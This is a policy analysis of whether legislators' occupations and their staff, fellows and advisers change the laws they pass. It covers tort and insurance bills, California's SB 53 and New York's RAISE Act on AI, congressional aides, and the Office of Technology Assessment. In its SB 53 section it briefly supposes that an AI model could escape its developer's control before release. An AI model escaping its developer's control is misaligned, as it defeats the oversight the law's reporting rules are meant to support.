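Tort law decides when an injured person can sue for compensation, and many American lawyers make their living from it. Most "tort reform" bills are meant to reduce the number of lawsuits or the size of the payments. *The Role of Lawyer-Legislators in Shaping the Law* (Matter and Stutzer, 2015) covers 64 votes on tort bills in Congress and 17 state legislatures between 1995 and 2014. It compares members who had practiced law with all other members, including those who had only a law degree.

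On 14 federal votes, lawyers were 7.3 percentage points less likely than otherwise similar colleagues to support limits on lawsuits. On 38 state votes, the gap was 6.9 points. Lawyers were more likely than others to support bills that made it easier to sue.

Matter and Stutzer found little support for the idea that the gap arises because lawyers are more liberal or come from districts that like lawsuits. The gap remained when they controlled for ideology, and lawyers did not vote distinctively in random samples of votes on other subjects. Lawyers who had narrowly beaten a non-lawyer also voted much like lawyers in general, so their districts are unlikely to explain the gap.

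Better knowledge of the law, a third possible explanation, shouldn't by itself push lawyers toward one side, because legal scholars disagree about whether tort reform helps the public. Matter and Stutzer think private interest explains at least part of the gap, since legislators may return to practice after leaving office. State lawyer-legislators who had reached their term limit were more likely to vote for expanding tort law than those who could run again, perhaps because they no longer had to worry about voters. Years of representing injured clients could also give someone a sincere belief in lawsuits, and researchers can't distinguish that belief from self-interest by looking at a voting record.

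About a third of House members were lawyers in this period, so the 7.3-point gap between them and their colleagues on tort bills amounts to roughly 11 votes (145 × 0.073), enough to decide a close bill. No more than nine current House members have worked as engineers. If they differed from their colleagues by as much on technology bills, the effect would be less than one vote.

### Insurers writing insurance law

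A small group can have more influence before the vote, when members decide which bills to write. *What Happens When Insurers Make the Insurance Laws?* (Hansen, Carnes and Gray, 2018) studied this in 30 states. People who had worked in insurance held about 2.6% of the seats but were primary sponsors of 6.3% of the 3,706 insurance bills introduced in 2011 and 2012.

They had some part in 13% of the bills if cosponsors and members of sponsoring committees count too. This larger figure exaggerates their role, because many bills have several sponsors. If five legislators chosen at random sponsored a bill, there would be a 12% chance that at least one of them came from insurance (1 − 0.974⁵).

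A research assistant read 500 of the bills to determine whom they helped, and the researchers used the results to train software that sorted the rest. In a test, the software matched the human reading for 73% of the bills. Of the bills backed by legislators from the insurance industry, 49% favored the industry, compared with 42% of the others. Controlling for the main sponsor's party, district and personal characteristics reduced the gap to about three percentage points, small enough to be due to chance. Much of the apparent effect of working in insurance may therefore arise because legislators from the industry are more often Republicans.

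Legislatures with more insurers also considered fewer insurance bills and amendments, which suggests that insurers discourage new regulation. But the size of the effect is very uncertain. Legislatures considered an average of 516 insurance bills and amendments, and one with 5% insurers considered between 118 and 472 fewer than one with none, depending on the statistical model.

Landry (2020), in *How Politicians' Occupational Backgrounds Structure Politics*, tried to measure how electing people from an industry affects that industry. Using records of almost 20,000 state legislators, he compared people with different occupations who had represented the same district. Legislators were more likely to sit on committees related to their old occupation, and they received more money from companies in that industry. But he detected no change in premium taxes, insurance requirements or other measures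 linked to the insurance industry's profits in states that elected more insurers.

A former AI company employee would probably also end up on a technology committee, with donors from the industry. Voters who elect the employee for technical knowledge may get someone who favors the industry. But a technology career doesn't always make a politician sympathetic to the industry. AI investors spent millions to defeat Alex Bores, who had worked in technology.

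### Manual workers, veterans and effectiveness

Nicholas Carnes, who worked on the insurance study, had earlier examined House members who served between 1901 and 1996. Those who had held working-class jobs took more liberal positions on economic policy than their colleagues, especially colleagues from business. In a 2013 book, he found that they also worked harder on economic bills, judging by how many they introduced and how many cosponsors they recruited. Hansen and colleagues point out that his data recorded a bill's subject but not whether it would help workers.

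Military service may affect how well members pass bills on any subject. *Veteran lawmakers are more effective and bipartisan, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes Joseph Amoroso's comparison of the Legislative Effectiveness Scores of House members from 1995 to 2021. Members who had served on active duty scored about 20% higher than non-veterans after controls for seniority, committee posts and party leadership, which is about half the advantage of belonging to the majority party. Military service may teach cooperation, or cooperative people may be more likely to enlist.

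Lawyers seem to have an advantage in state legislatures. In *Prior Experience and State Legislative Effectiveness*, Hansen and Treul (2024) analyzed 51,929 records, each covering one legislator for one term. They predicted an effectiveness score of 1.28 for lawyers and 0.86 for former government employees. Both predictions are for an ordinary member of the majority party, so comparing them with each other is more informative than comparing either with the overall average of 1.

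Hansen and Treul suggest why an occupation might matter less in a legislature than outside it. An IT specialist who wins a seat has persuaded donors, party officials and voters, and may be as good at legislating as the lawyers who did the same, even if the average lawyer is better at negotiating a bill than the average IT specialist. Their data cover 44 occupational groups, but they tested only law, government and politics.

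A technical career might still help by giving a member of Congress a subject to specialize in. According to Democracy, a political journal, the most effective members concentrate on areas where their old profession, their district's concerns and their committee seats overlap. An example would be an engineer who represents a district with chip factories and sits on the Science Committee.

### What is known about scientists and doctors

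Very few studies have tested whether scientists, engineers or doctors legislate differently. The best two come from Britain, where party leaders have much more control over votes than leaders in Congress do. The political scientist Mark Goodwin studied 20 votes on a 2008 law that set rules for fertility treatment and research on human embryos. Of the 649 members of Parliament who could vote, 54 had a degree or job in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or medicine.

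Once Goodwin took party into account, the scientifically trained members were no more likely than others to oppose limits on research, to turn up for the votes, or to disagree with most of their party. This held even on free votes, when parties let members decide for themselves, so party discipline can't explain the whole result.

With only 54 such members, though, Goodwin could easily have missed a modest effect. On an evenly divided vote, chance would typically move their share of yes votes by about seven points, as much as the gap between lawyers and others on tort bills. Combining 20 votes helps less than it seems to, because the same members cast them. The abstract of his journal article, *Political Science?* (2015), reports "no strong evidence" of a difference, which does not show that there was none.

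Goodwin also thinks the scientifically trained members may have influenced their colleagues before the votes, in committee, where they had examined the proposals at unusual length. If their colleagues then followed the committee's recommendations, members with and without scientific training would vote alike because the scientists had persuaded the others.

Myers and Coffé, in *MPs with both an educational and occupational background in STEM*, studied the private members' bills proposed between 2015 and 2017. Members introduce these bills on their own account, and few become law. Members with a STEM background were no more likely than others to propose at least one bill on a STEM subject. But those with both a degree and a career in STEM devoted 35% of their proposals to such subjects, compared with 25% for members without that background.

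That difference appeared among cosponsors but not among the members who presented the bills. Myers and Coffé suggest that other members recruit scientists as cosponsors to make a bill look better informed. Of the 58 STEM bills, 38 concerned health or other life sciences, so the results provide little evidence about computing.

A scientific background did not determine who became an advocate for science in Parliament, according to interviews with former British politicians described on an LSE blog. This is consistent with Goodwin's votes.

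Research on American doctors in office has mostly counted them. In Pafford's *Commentary on "House Calls"*, a physician notes that a survey of doctors who served in Congress between 2005 and 2015 didn't address whether they made Congress better at writing health policy.

The most striking result for scientists in office comes from a study of mayors, who run local governments rather than write national laws. In *When Science Strikes Back*, Dos Passos and Cubillos (2023) compared Brazilian towns where a candidate with a STEM degree and job had narrowly won or narrowly lost the 2016 election. Chance largely decides such close elections, so the two groups of towns should be similar. They estimated that electing the STEM candidate prevented about 103 Covid-19 deaths per 100,000 people in 2020.

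This estimate is hard to believe, because the average death rate in the sample was 87 per 100,000. For the estimate to be right, towns where the STEM candidate narrowly lost would need a rate of at least 103. Only about 35 towns had elections close enough to count, so a few unusual ones could produce such a result. Across all 98 towns, those with STEM mayors had a slightly higher death rate, 95 against 80. In a larger group of Brazilian towns, Bastos and Sánchez (2024) found that highly educated mayors spent public money differently but did not get measurably better results.

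### Separating knowledge from party and self-interest

Engineers in Congress believe their training helps. In *Blueprint for Success in Congress* (Guinto, 2025), Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, says that engineers define a problem, plan a solution, carry it out and convince others that it is right. Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, thinks more engineers would help Congress notice problems such as AI sooner. Both may be right about how they work, but good lawyers and business owners could describe themselves much the same way. Guinto was also writing for an engineering trade association.

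Even if technical training improves legislators' reasoning, it may not lead them to the same position on AI. Computer scientists disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. Obernolte and Bores both have technical training but took opposite sides on state AI laws. Party explains some of that disagreement but not all of it, since Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who used to work at Google, sponsored an AI transparency bill against the White House's wishes.

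A researcher could measure the effect of knowledge by comparing technically trained legislators with colleagues from the same party who cared equally about technology. Close races between an engineer and a non-engineer would help, as they did in the study of lawyers, but finding enough of them would be difficult. All the state legislatures together have fewer than 100 scientists and engineers, so a researcher would probably have to combine several decades of elections.

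That researcher would also need a way to judge the quality of a law. Effectiveness scores measure whether a bill passed, and the insurance study measured whom a bill favored. Neither would show whether a definition covered the right AI models or whether a company could evade a safety rule. The researcher would have to read the laws and follow how their texts changed to find that out.

### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

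Wiener had plenty of technical help with SB 1047. In California, advocacy groups can formally sponsor a bill, which often means proposing the idea and helping to draft the text. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (now Encode AI). The Center for AI Safety's director, Dan Hendrycks, is a machine-learning researcher.

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, along with some modified versions of them. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor each year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

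In August 2024, after criticism from companies including Anthropic, Wiener narrowed the bill. He removed a proposed state agency for advanced models and criminal penalties for lying to it. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm instead of providing "reasonable assurance" against it. He also cut much of the state attorney general's proposed power to sue a company before any harm had occurred.

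Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Wiener's technical advisers knew about that objection, which a computer scientist might also have anticipated, but they still thought size was the best available test. Bores used the same thresholds in his own bill the next year.

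### The expert working group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads Berkeley's college of computing; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June.

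The group took no position on any bill. It recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, that outsiders be able to test models, that companies report serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also warned against relying on one fixed measure, such as the amount of computation, to decide which models to regulate.

Wiener had started again in early 2025 with a much smaller bill, SB 53. It protected whistleblowers at AI companies and included plans for a public computing cluster for researchers. In July he added rules on publishing safety plans and reporting incidents, which he said would put the group's recommendations into law. Encode AI and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, joined by the Secure AI Project, another group that advocates AI safety laws.

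The July version of the bill required outside audits starting in 2030, but Wiener dropped them in September, before the final votes. He also limited the most demanding rules to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

SB 53 requires these large developers to publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models inside the company. These summaries matter because a model can do damage before its release, for example by escaping its developer's control. This reporting requirement is one of the most technically thoughtful parts of the law, and a lawyer wrote it with expert help.

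The law kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations despite the experts' warning. But it requires California's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, so legislators won't have to notice by themselves when the threshold is out of date.

### The RAISE Act

Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. Its sponsor in the state Senate was Andrew Gounardes, a lawyer who had written a New York law on addictive social media feeds. The first version required safety plans, annual outside audits, incident reports and protection for employees who raised concerns. Both chambers passed the bill in June without the audits or the employee protections.

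Even so, the bill banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which SB 53 never attempted to do. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. It also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a more powerful one. A rule based only on training costs would miss such models. A computer scientist should notice this kind of gap, although an adviser could have pointed it out to a lawyer.

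Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on the bill. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Hochul reportedly wanted to replace most of the text with California's. The sponsors accepted much of that language but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and gained a new state office to oversee developers. Hochul then signed the bill in December. The legislature passed the changes in 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

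| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main author | Wiener, lawyer | Wiener, lawyer | Bores, computer scientist | Bores, with the governor |
| Main test for who is covered | Over $100 million to train one model | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million in total training costs | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
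| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million | $10 million, $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, $3 million for repeat violations |

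(All four versions also use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. SB 53 shortens its deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.)

### What the sponsors' training added

Wiener, a lawyer, and Bores, a computer scientist, ended up with very similar laws, mainly because Hochul used Wiener's law to rewrite Bores's. New York's version is somewhat stricter about incidents and enforcement. Both governors rejected a ban on releasing dangerous models, and neither state kept the audits. Bores's training may have shaped the first draft, but it didn't protect the parts that the industry and the governor disliked most.

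Bores did get his law faster, in nine months from introduction to signature. But he had two advantages that Wiener lacked in 2024. He could learn from the fight over SB 1047, and Hochul had a law from another large Democratic state to copy.

A committed lawyer with good advisers therefore did about as well as a committed computer scientist, judging by the text of the law. But Wiener had unusual advantages. He represented San Francisco, where many AI researchers live, and three organizations worked on each of his bills. The governor also commissioned a report that showed everyone what he might sign. A lawyer in a state legislature with a small staff, a short session and no local AI industry would have much less help, so technical training might matter more there.

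Training may also help a sponsor answer lobbyists in private negotiations, but the surviving drafts show only which provisions were removed, so they can't establish which bad arguments Bores defeated.

### Sponsors in Texas, Connecticut and Colorado

Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican with a physics degree and a career in investment, wrote his state's main AI law. His first draft, filed in December 2024, would have put broad duties on companies that use AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Business groups and conservatives objected. In March 2025 he replaced it with a much narrower bill, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June.

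The Texas law mostly bans building or using AI systems for a harmful purpose, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating illegally. It also lets companies test new products under relaxed rules. Unlike California's law, it doesn't require safety plans for the most advanced models. Capriglione and Bores both have technical degrees, but their laws reflect what a Republican legislature in Texas and a Democratic one in New York were willing to pass.

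James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, ran a college admissions consultancy and has not had a technical career. He taught himself about AI and organized a working group of legislators from many states. The Connecticut Senate passed his bill on AI and discrimination in 2024 and again in 2025. It died in the House both times because Governor Ned Lamont, another Democrat, opposed it.

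Maroney's bill succeeded first in Colorado, where legislators based much of their 2024 AI law on it. The governor signed the law despite serious doubts. Its chief Senate sponsor was Robert Rodriguez, the majority leader. Its two House sponsors were Brianna Titone, who trained as a geologist, and Manny Rutinel, whom 314 Action later helped elect to Congress as a scientist.

The Colorado law had two technically trained sponsors, but companies still complained that it was vague and expensive to follow. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 because members couldn't agree on how to fix it.

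## What staff, fellows and advisers achieve

California's SB 53 drew on the report of an expert working group, but nobody can know what the state would have passed without it. In smaller cases, researchers have tested the effect of expert help by giving it to randomly chosen politicians and comparing them with the rest.

### Matching researchers with congressional offices

In 2019 a team based at Pennsylvania State University ran what seems to be the first randomized trial of expert help in Congress. Ninety-six congressional offices agreed to take part in the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a program on child and family policy, and half of them got the full program. Its staff asked each office's aides what they were working on and what they needed to know, then introduced them to relevant researchers. The researchers, who had trained in how Congress works and in the rules on lobbying, met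 the aides, wrote short briefs and sometimes commented on draft bills. The other 48 offices received only publicly available research material.

In *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues then read the bills that the offices introduced in the six months after the program began. They found 405 bills on children and families, 108 of which mentioned research, for example by referring to a finding or calling for a new study. They report that "23.30% more" of the offices in the program introduced at least one such bill.

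That figure is ambiguous. About 65% of offices introduced such a bill, so a gap of 23 percentage points would mean that roughly 77% of offices in the program did, and 54% of the others. If the share was instead 23% larger in relative terms, the figures would be about 72% and 58%. This smaller gap amounts to around six offices and could easily be chance, so the reported figure is probably in percentage points. The two groups were equally likely to introduce a bill on children and families, so the program changed what offices wrote rather than whether they wrote anything.

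The trial shows less about the quality of law. A bill counted even if it only asked for a study, and Crowley and colleagues did not track whether the bills passed or worked. In a survey, aides in the program valued research 7% more than other aides did as a way to understand an issue, but no more as a direct basis for designing a policy. The offices had also volunteered, and an office with no interest in research might have ignored the help. The team was also evaluating its own program.

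In an earlier pilot, ten congressional offices made 79 requests for briefs, speakers and analysis, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*, so some offices clearly want this kind of help. The program also affected the researchers. Those without its support became less active in policy during the trial, while those in the program kept up their contacts.

### Briefing state legislators

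Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, tested whether information changes which bills legislators support. He worked for the veterans' caucus in the legislature of an unnamed Southern state, where 16 bills about veterans were pending. Each of 76 legislators got a private briefing on four of these bills, chosen at random, with a short report on the problem, the current law and the cost. Zelizer said in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* that he held the briefings himself.

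Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the others. Most of the increase came from legislators who often cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor. The briefings seem to have given sympathetic legislators enough confidence to add their names, without persuading unsympathetic ones.

One of the 16 bills had a serious drafting error, which the briefings covered. The sponsor later fixed it, but only about 76% of the legislators who had been briefed voted for the bill, against 93% of those who had not. Zelizer warns that this is a single bill that he picked out after the fact. Still, the result is rare direct evidence that technical advice can make legislators more cautious about a badly written bill.

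Conditions in this legislature favored the staffer. Its members had little staff of their own, no registered lobbyist represented veterans, and no committee specialized in the subject. Few politicians want to oppose veterans. A legislator considering an AI bill will usually hear from several experts who disagree, some of whom work for companies with money to spend on the next election, so one more briefing would probably matter less.

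It also matters who gives the briefing. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports an experiment in the same legislature the next year, in which two people gave the same information to different legislators. One was the caucus staffer, and the other was an advocate, a disabled veteran who had interned there and knew many of the members. After an adjustment for the bills each happened to cover, the staffer's briefings raised support by about four percentage points, while the advocate's had no detectable effect.

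Camp and colleagues ran three more experiments in a Northern state, in which lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators research on education funding and asked them to support it on social media. The lobbying had no detectable effect in any of the three. But email is a weak form of lobbying, and in one experiment no legislator in either group posted anything. The comparison of the staffer with the advocate is more useful, although it involves only two people, who may have differed in charm as well as employer. It suggests that an expert inside a legislature has an advantage over an equally well-informed one outside it.

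Information about voters can influence legislators too. For *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote*, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico in 2008 about the governor's spending proposals. They gave a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts, and those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. The evidence that information changes votes is therefore stronger for information about voters than for information about policy, where Zelizer could examine only one contested vote. That fits the view of people who would rather pressure sitting politicians.

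### Advice to mayors in Brazil

Brazilian mayors can adopt many policies on their own, so a trial there could measure whether they adopted a policy rather than whether they supported it. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with an association of local governments that was holding a convention for mayors. They randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described experiments in which such letters had increased payment, and the mayors took home a summary.

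About 38% of the invited mayors attended the session. Fifteen to 24 months later, 32% of the towns in the comparison group were using reminder letters. Attending raised a town's chance of using them by 10 percentage points. Averaged over all invited mayors, whether or not they attended, the gain was about four points (10 × 0.38).

The mayors may have responded to the evidence, or the session may have reminded them of an idea they had forgotten. In a separate experiment by Hjort and colleagues, 764 local officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to learn the results of research on programs for young children. Most changed their estimates after seeing a result, but about a quarter did not.

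The Brazilian result shows that ignorance can be the main obstacle to a good policy when the person who learns about it has the power to act and little reason not to. Reminder letters are cheap and have no organized opponents. But a member of Congress who becomes convinced that AI developers should test their models for a certain danger can't simply order them to do it.

### What aides add to an office

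An aide may work on a bill for months, while a briefing lasts less than an hour. Nobody has randomly assigned aides to members, so researchers follow aides who change jobs to estimate their influence. If an office writes more bills as soon as an aide arrives, and the aide's old office writes fewer, the aide is probably part of the reason.

Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns*, applied this method to House payroll records from 2016 to 2022, which include about 2,800 people who switched offices. They measured output by the bills a member sponsored or cosponsored at introduction. They attribute at least 40% of the difference in output between high- and low-performing offices to staff, and the rest to the member and the office. The staff's share was similar for bills that became law, but only 20% to 25% for bills that got out of committee or passed the House. Committee staff and party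 leaders have more control over those stages.

The effect appeared in the quarter an aide arrived and disappeared from the old office in the quarter the aide left. It seems to come from the aide's own work, not from habits that colleagues pick up. This is discouraging for someone planning to spend a year in Congress, because the office may be no more productive after they leave than it was before they arrived.

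Kao and Ji measured how much offices produce, so an aide who drafts bad bills still adds to the total. Their method also can't separate skill from priorities, since some members care more about helping constituents than about writing bills. Their study shows that the people in these jobs make a difference, but not whether a computer scientist would make a bigger difference than a lawyer.

Aides seem to have less influence over partisan positions. Kao and Ji found that members, not their staff, account for most of the ideological distance between the parties, but that staff account for about 80% of the differences between offices on less partisan questions. An aide may therefore have more freedom on a technical AI question before the parties take sides on it.

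Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, looked for the same influence by comparing members who had employed the same aide between 1997 and 2011. If aides carry knowledge and opinions from one boss to the next, those members should resemble each other more than their party, district and seniority would predict.

Members who had shared aides were slightly more alike in their effectiveness and voting. When two members had shared a senior aide, such as a chief of staff, a one-point difference in one member's Legislative Effectiveness Score went with a difference of about 0.04 in the other's. The voting link appeared when senior and policy aides were counted together but not with senior aides alone, perhaps because policy aides advise on most of the routine votes.

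Members might also hire aides from colleagues they already resemble. To check, Montgomery and Nyhan looked at members who had shared junior aides, who have little say over bills or votes. Those members were not noticeably alike, which supports the idea that senior aides have influence. A second check, using aides who had not yet moved, was less conclusive. In Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico, state representatives who shared an aide did not consistently vote alike. The evidence that aides change how much an office gets done is stronger than the evidence that they change how its member votes.

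An aide's value also depends on the legislator they work for. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* found that, among first-term members, five more years of combined staff experience was associated with an effectiveness score about 11% higher, although the true figure could be close to zero or as high as 21%. Among committee chairs, seven and a half more years was associated with a score one point higher, a difference as large as the average member's entire score. Second-term members gained too, but by the third term the benefit had faded for everyone except chairs.

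New members' legislative staff averaged 6.4 years of combined experience on congressional staffs, less than half the figure for other members. An engineer who arrives from a technology company has none of this experience. A first-term member who wants to pass an AI law may therefore need a veteran aide at least as much as a technical one.

Members can also lose staff suddenly. In 1995 the House abolished its legislative service organizations, groups of members who pooled money to employ shared policy staff. The leaders of these groups became less effective lawmakers afterwards, according to LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker*.

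### Why Congress keeps losing its experts

The average House aide in Kao and Ji's data earned just under $45,000 a year and stayed for just over two years. In 2022 the House set $45,000 as the minimum salary for full-time staff, which helped the most junior aides but did little to help the House compete with technology companies. Aides often have to change offices to get a promotion, because each office has few posts and the person in the job above may not leave.

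They can also lose their jobs when their member retires or loses an election. *Expertise acquisition in Congress* (Fong, Lowande and Rauh, 2024) found that only 30% of staff whose member retired or lost were still working in Congress at the end of the next year, compared with 68% of staff whose member won. An AI specialist working for a member from a competitive district faces this risk every two years.

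Job insecurity affects which skills aides learn. Fong and colleagues studied who attended free courses on investigating federal agencies, which three nonprofits ran between 2011 and 2021. Offices whose member was staying sent 36% more people than offices whose member was in a final term. Knowing how to question an agency is useful in Congress but less so elsewhere, so an aide who may soon be out of work has little reason to learn it.

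Knowledge of AI probably creates the opposite problem. Fong and colleagues rely on an old idea in labor economics, that people will pay for their own training if many employers want the skills, but their current employer must then pay them more to keep them. Aides have good reason to learn about AI because companies, think tanks and lobbying firms all want people who understand it, but Congress would then struggle to keep them. Training aides in AI may therefore supply lobbying firms with staff, while paying experienced specialists to stay would address the actual shortage.

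Many senior congressional aides think Congress lacks expertise and time. In a 2016 survey, 81% of them called access to nonpartisan policy expertise very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with what they had, according to the Brennan Center. Two thirds thought it very important that members have enough time and resources to understand legislation, but only 6% were very satisfied that they did, according to Good Authority's *Congress just doesn't know enough to do its job well. Here's why*. More experts would not help much with the lack of time unless they also read some of the legislation for members.

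### The fellowships

Fellowships bring in specialists whom Congress would not otherwise hire. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs the oldest and largest program. Applicants need a doctorate, or a master's degree in engineering plus several years of work experience. Scientific societies choose and pay many of the fellows who go to Congress. At the American Geophysical Union, for example, a committee that includes former fellows reads the applications and interviews the finalists, according to its *Review Process*.

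In 2025–26 the program shrank by almost half, from 281 fellows to 148. Congress received 38 of them and the executive branch 102, while the others went to a court research agency, outside organizations and one special fellowship (AAAS, 2025). Federal agencies pay for many of the executive fellows, so cuts to those agencies probably explain much of the fall. For 2026–27 AAAS has added a group of fellows who will work on AI in the legislative branch, according to Vanderbilt School of Medicine's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025).

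When the program had more than 250 fellows a year, its budget was over $16 million, according to AAAS's *Who We Are*. That is about $64,000 per fellow, although the real cost may be higher if host agencies and societies pay some of the salaries directly.

TechCongress is much smaller and doesn't require a doctorate. Its 2026 fellows joined members' offices and committees in both chambers. TechCongress says their subjects include AI, data privacy, cybersecurity and export controls. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains its fellows, who work on AI and biotechnology, before they start.

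A fellow in the right office can help change how companies behave without a new law. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher, joined Senator Ron Wyden's staff as a TechCongress fellow in 2017 and stayed on. In 2018 Wyden's office revealed that a prison telephone company was letting police track almost any American mobile phone without checking that they had a warrant. The large phone carriers soon promised to stop selling customers' locations to the middlemen involved. Getting that promise required someone who understood how the data moved and a senator willing to make the companies explain themselves.

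Programs publicize fellows like Soghoian, but no independent study seems to have compared offices that had a fellow with similar offices that didn't. AAAS has more than 4,600 former fellows, and many went on to work in policy, but people who apply for such a fellowship already want that kind of career. If more suitable offices asked for a fellow than a program could supply, the program could choose among them by lottery and, a year later, compare the bills of offices that got a fellow with the bills of those that didn't. The Penn State trial shows that congressional offices will accept such an arrangement.

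Without such a study, Kao and Ji's results suggest that a fellowship's lasting effect depends on whether the fellow stays in Congress. Horizon's figure of more than 90% entering policy or government jobs doesn't show how many fellows stay there, because it includes jobs outside Congress.

### Who pays the fellows

Private donors pay for many fellows, while a member's regular aides are paid with public money. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Horizon fellows were working in congressional offices involved in writing AI rules. Horizon's main funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded largely by the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had long treated catastrophic risk from AI as a priority.

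Critics told Politico that the money was drawing Congress's attention toward speculative disasters and away from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also feared that strict licensing rules would protect the largest developers from competition. Horizon denies that it screens fellows for ideology and says that host offices decide which fellows to take and what work to give them.

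The reply deals with direct control, but a program can influence policy without giving instructions. People who apply to a fellowship on AI and biotechnology are probably more worried about those technologies than the average aide, and they may suggest different witnesses or bills, though their bosses can reject the suggestions. The studies of aides give the critics some support, since staff seem to matter most in drafting and on questions that don't divide the parties.

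Like Horizon, AAAS has had donors with an interest in AI policy. Two months later Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for AAAS fellows working on AI in the Senate. Companies that Congress might regulate were therefore contributing to the salaries of its advisers, although AAAS chose the fellows. TechCongress avoids this conflict by refusing corporate money, but it still depends on foundations.

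Critics would have a stronger case if they showed that offices with Horizon fellows wrote different AI bills from similar offices without them, but nobody seems to have made that comparison. Public funding would remove the conflict of interest, though voters dislike Congress spending more on itself. A cheaper protection is for each office to publish who pays its fellows and keep those fellows off bills that directly affect the donor.

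### What the Office of Technology Assessment did

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because members were tired of relying on the executive branch for technical advice about its own projects. Committee leaders usually requested the studies, and the office's board of senators and representatives approved them. For each large study, the staff brought in a panel of outside scientists, company representatives and other people with a stake in the result. The final report laid out several options and the probable effects of each, but did not recommend one.

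The office's work on lie detectors illustrates its influence. In 1983 it reviewed the research and found little evidence that the machines could identify dishonest job applicants. Five years later Congress banned most private employers from using them that way. Unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned for the ban, so the office doesn't deserve all the credit, but it gave members of both parties a neutral account of the science.

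The office's work on missile defense made enemies. In 1984 Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defense secretary, wrote a paper for the office on President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. He judged a near-perfect defense too unlikely to base policy on. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but the office stood by it after asking outside experts to review it.

Many neutral reports took a year or two to complete, and by then the committee that requested one might have moved on to other issues. Members who needed advice on how to vote within days had to ask someone else.

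Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 election after promising to cut government, and wanted to start with Congress's own budget. The OTA cost about $22 million a year. Closing a whole agency was more visible than trimming several, and critics argued that the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the National Academies could do the same work. Some conservatives also thought the office leaned toward Democrats. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, persuaded the House to keep a smaller version, but the final budget did not include it, and the office closed in September 1995.

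The office's structure had left it with few defenders. It mostly served committee leaders, and Democrats had led every House committee for forty years. Many of the newly elected Republicans had never used it.

No study seems to have isolated the effect of the closure on the laws Congress passed. The nearest evidence comes from the legislature where Zelizer did his experiment, which had abolished a joint committee on veterans a few years earlier. The median House member cosponsored 12.5% of veterans' bills while the committee existed and 4.7% afterwards. Support for other kinds of bill did not fall in the same way. Legislators may have been less willing to back bills they no longer understood, but the committee had also promoted veterans' causes, so losing that promotion could also have contributed to the drop. Having fewer cosponsors also doesn't necessarily lead to worse laws.

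### What the Government Accountability Office now supplies

The GAO's technology team has taken over much of the OTA's old work. It writes technology assessments with policy options, as well as two-page explainers for busy aides. Its assessments of generative AI cover how companies train and test their models and how much electricity and water the systems use. The GAO has also published a framework that federal agencies can use to check their own AI systems.

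The GAO is harder for Congress to close than the OTA was, because it is a large agency with many other duties. But auditors usually look at how an existing program has performed, while a legislator considering rules for a new technology needs to know what might happen. The GAO also works mainly on subjects that committee leaders request or a law requires. A new member with a question about AI will usually get a quicker answer from the Congressional Research Service.

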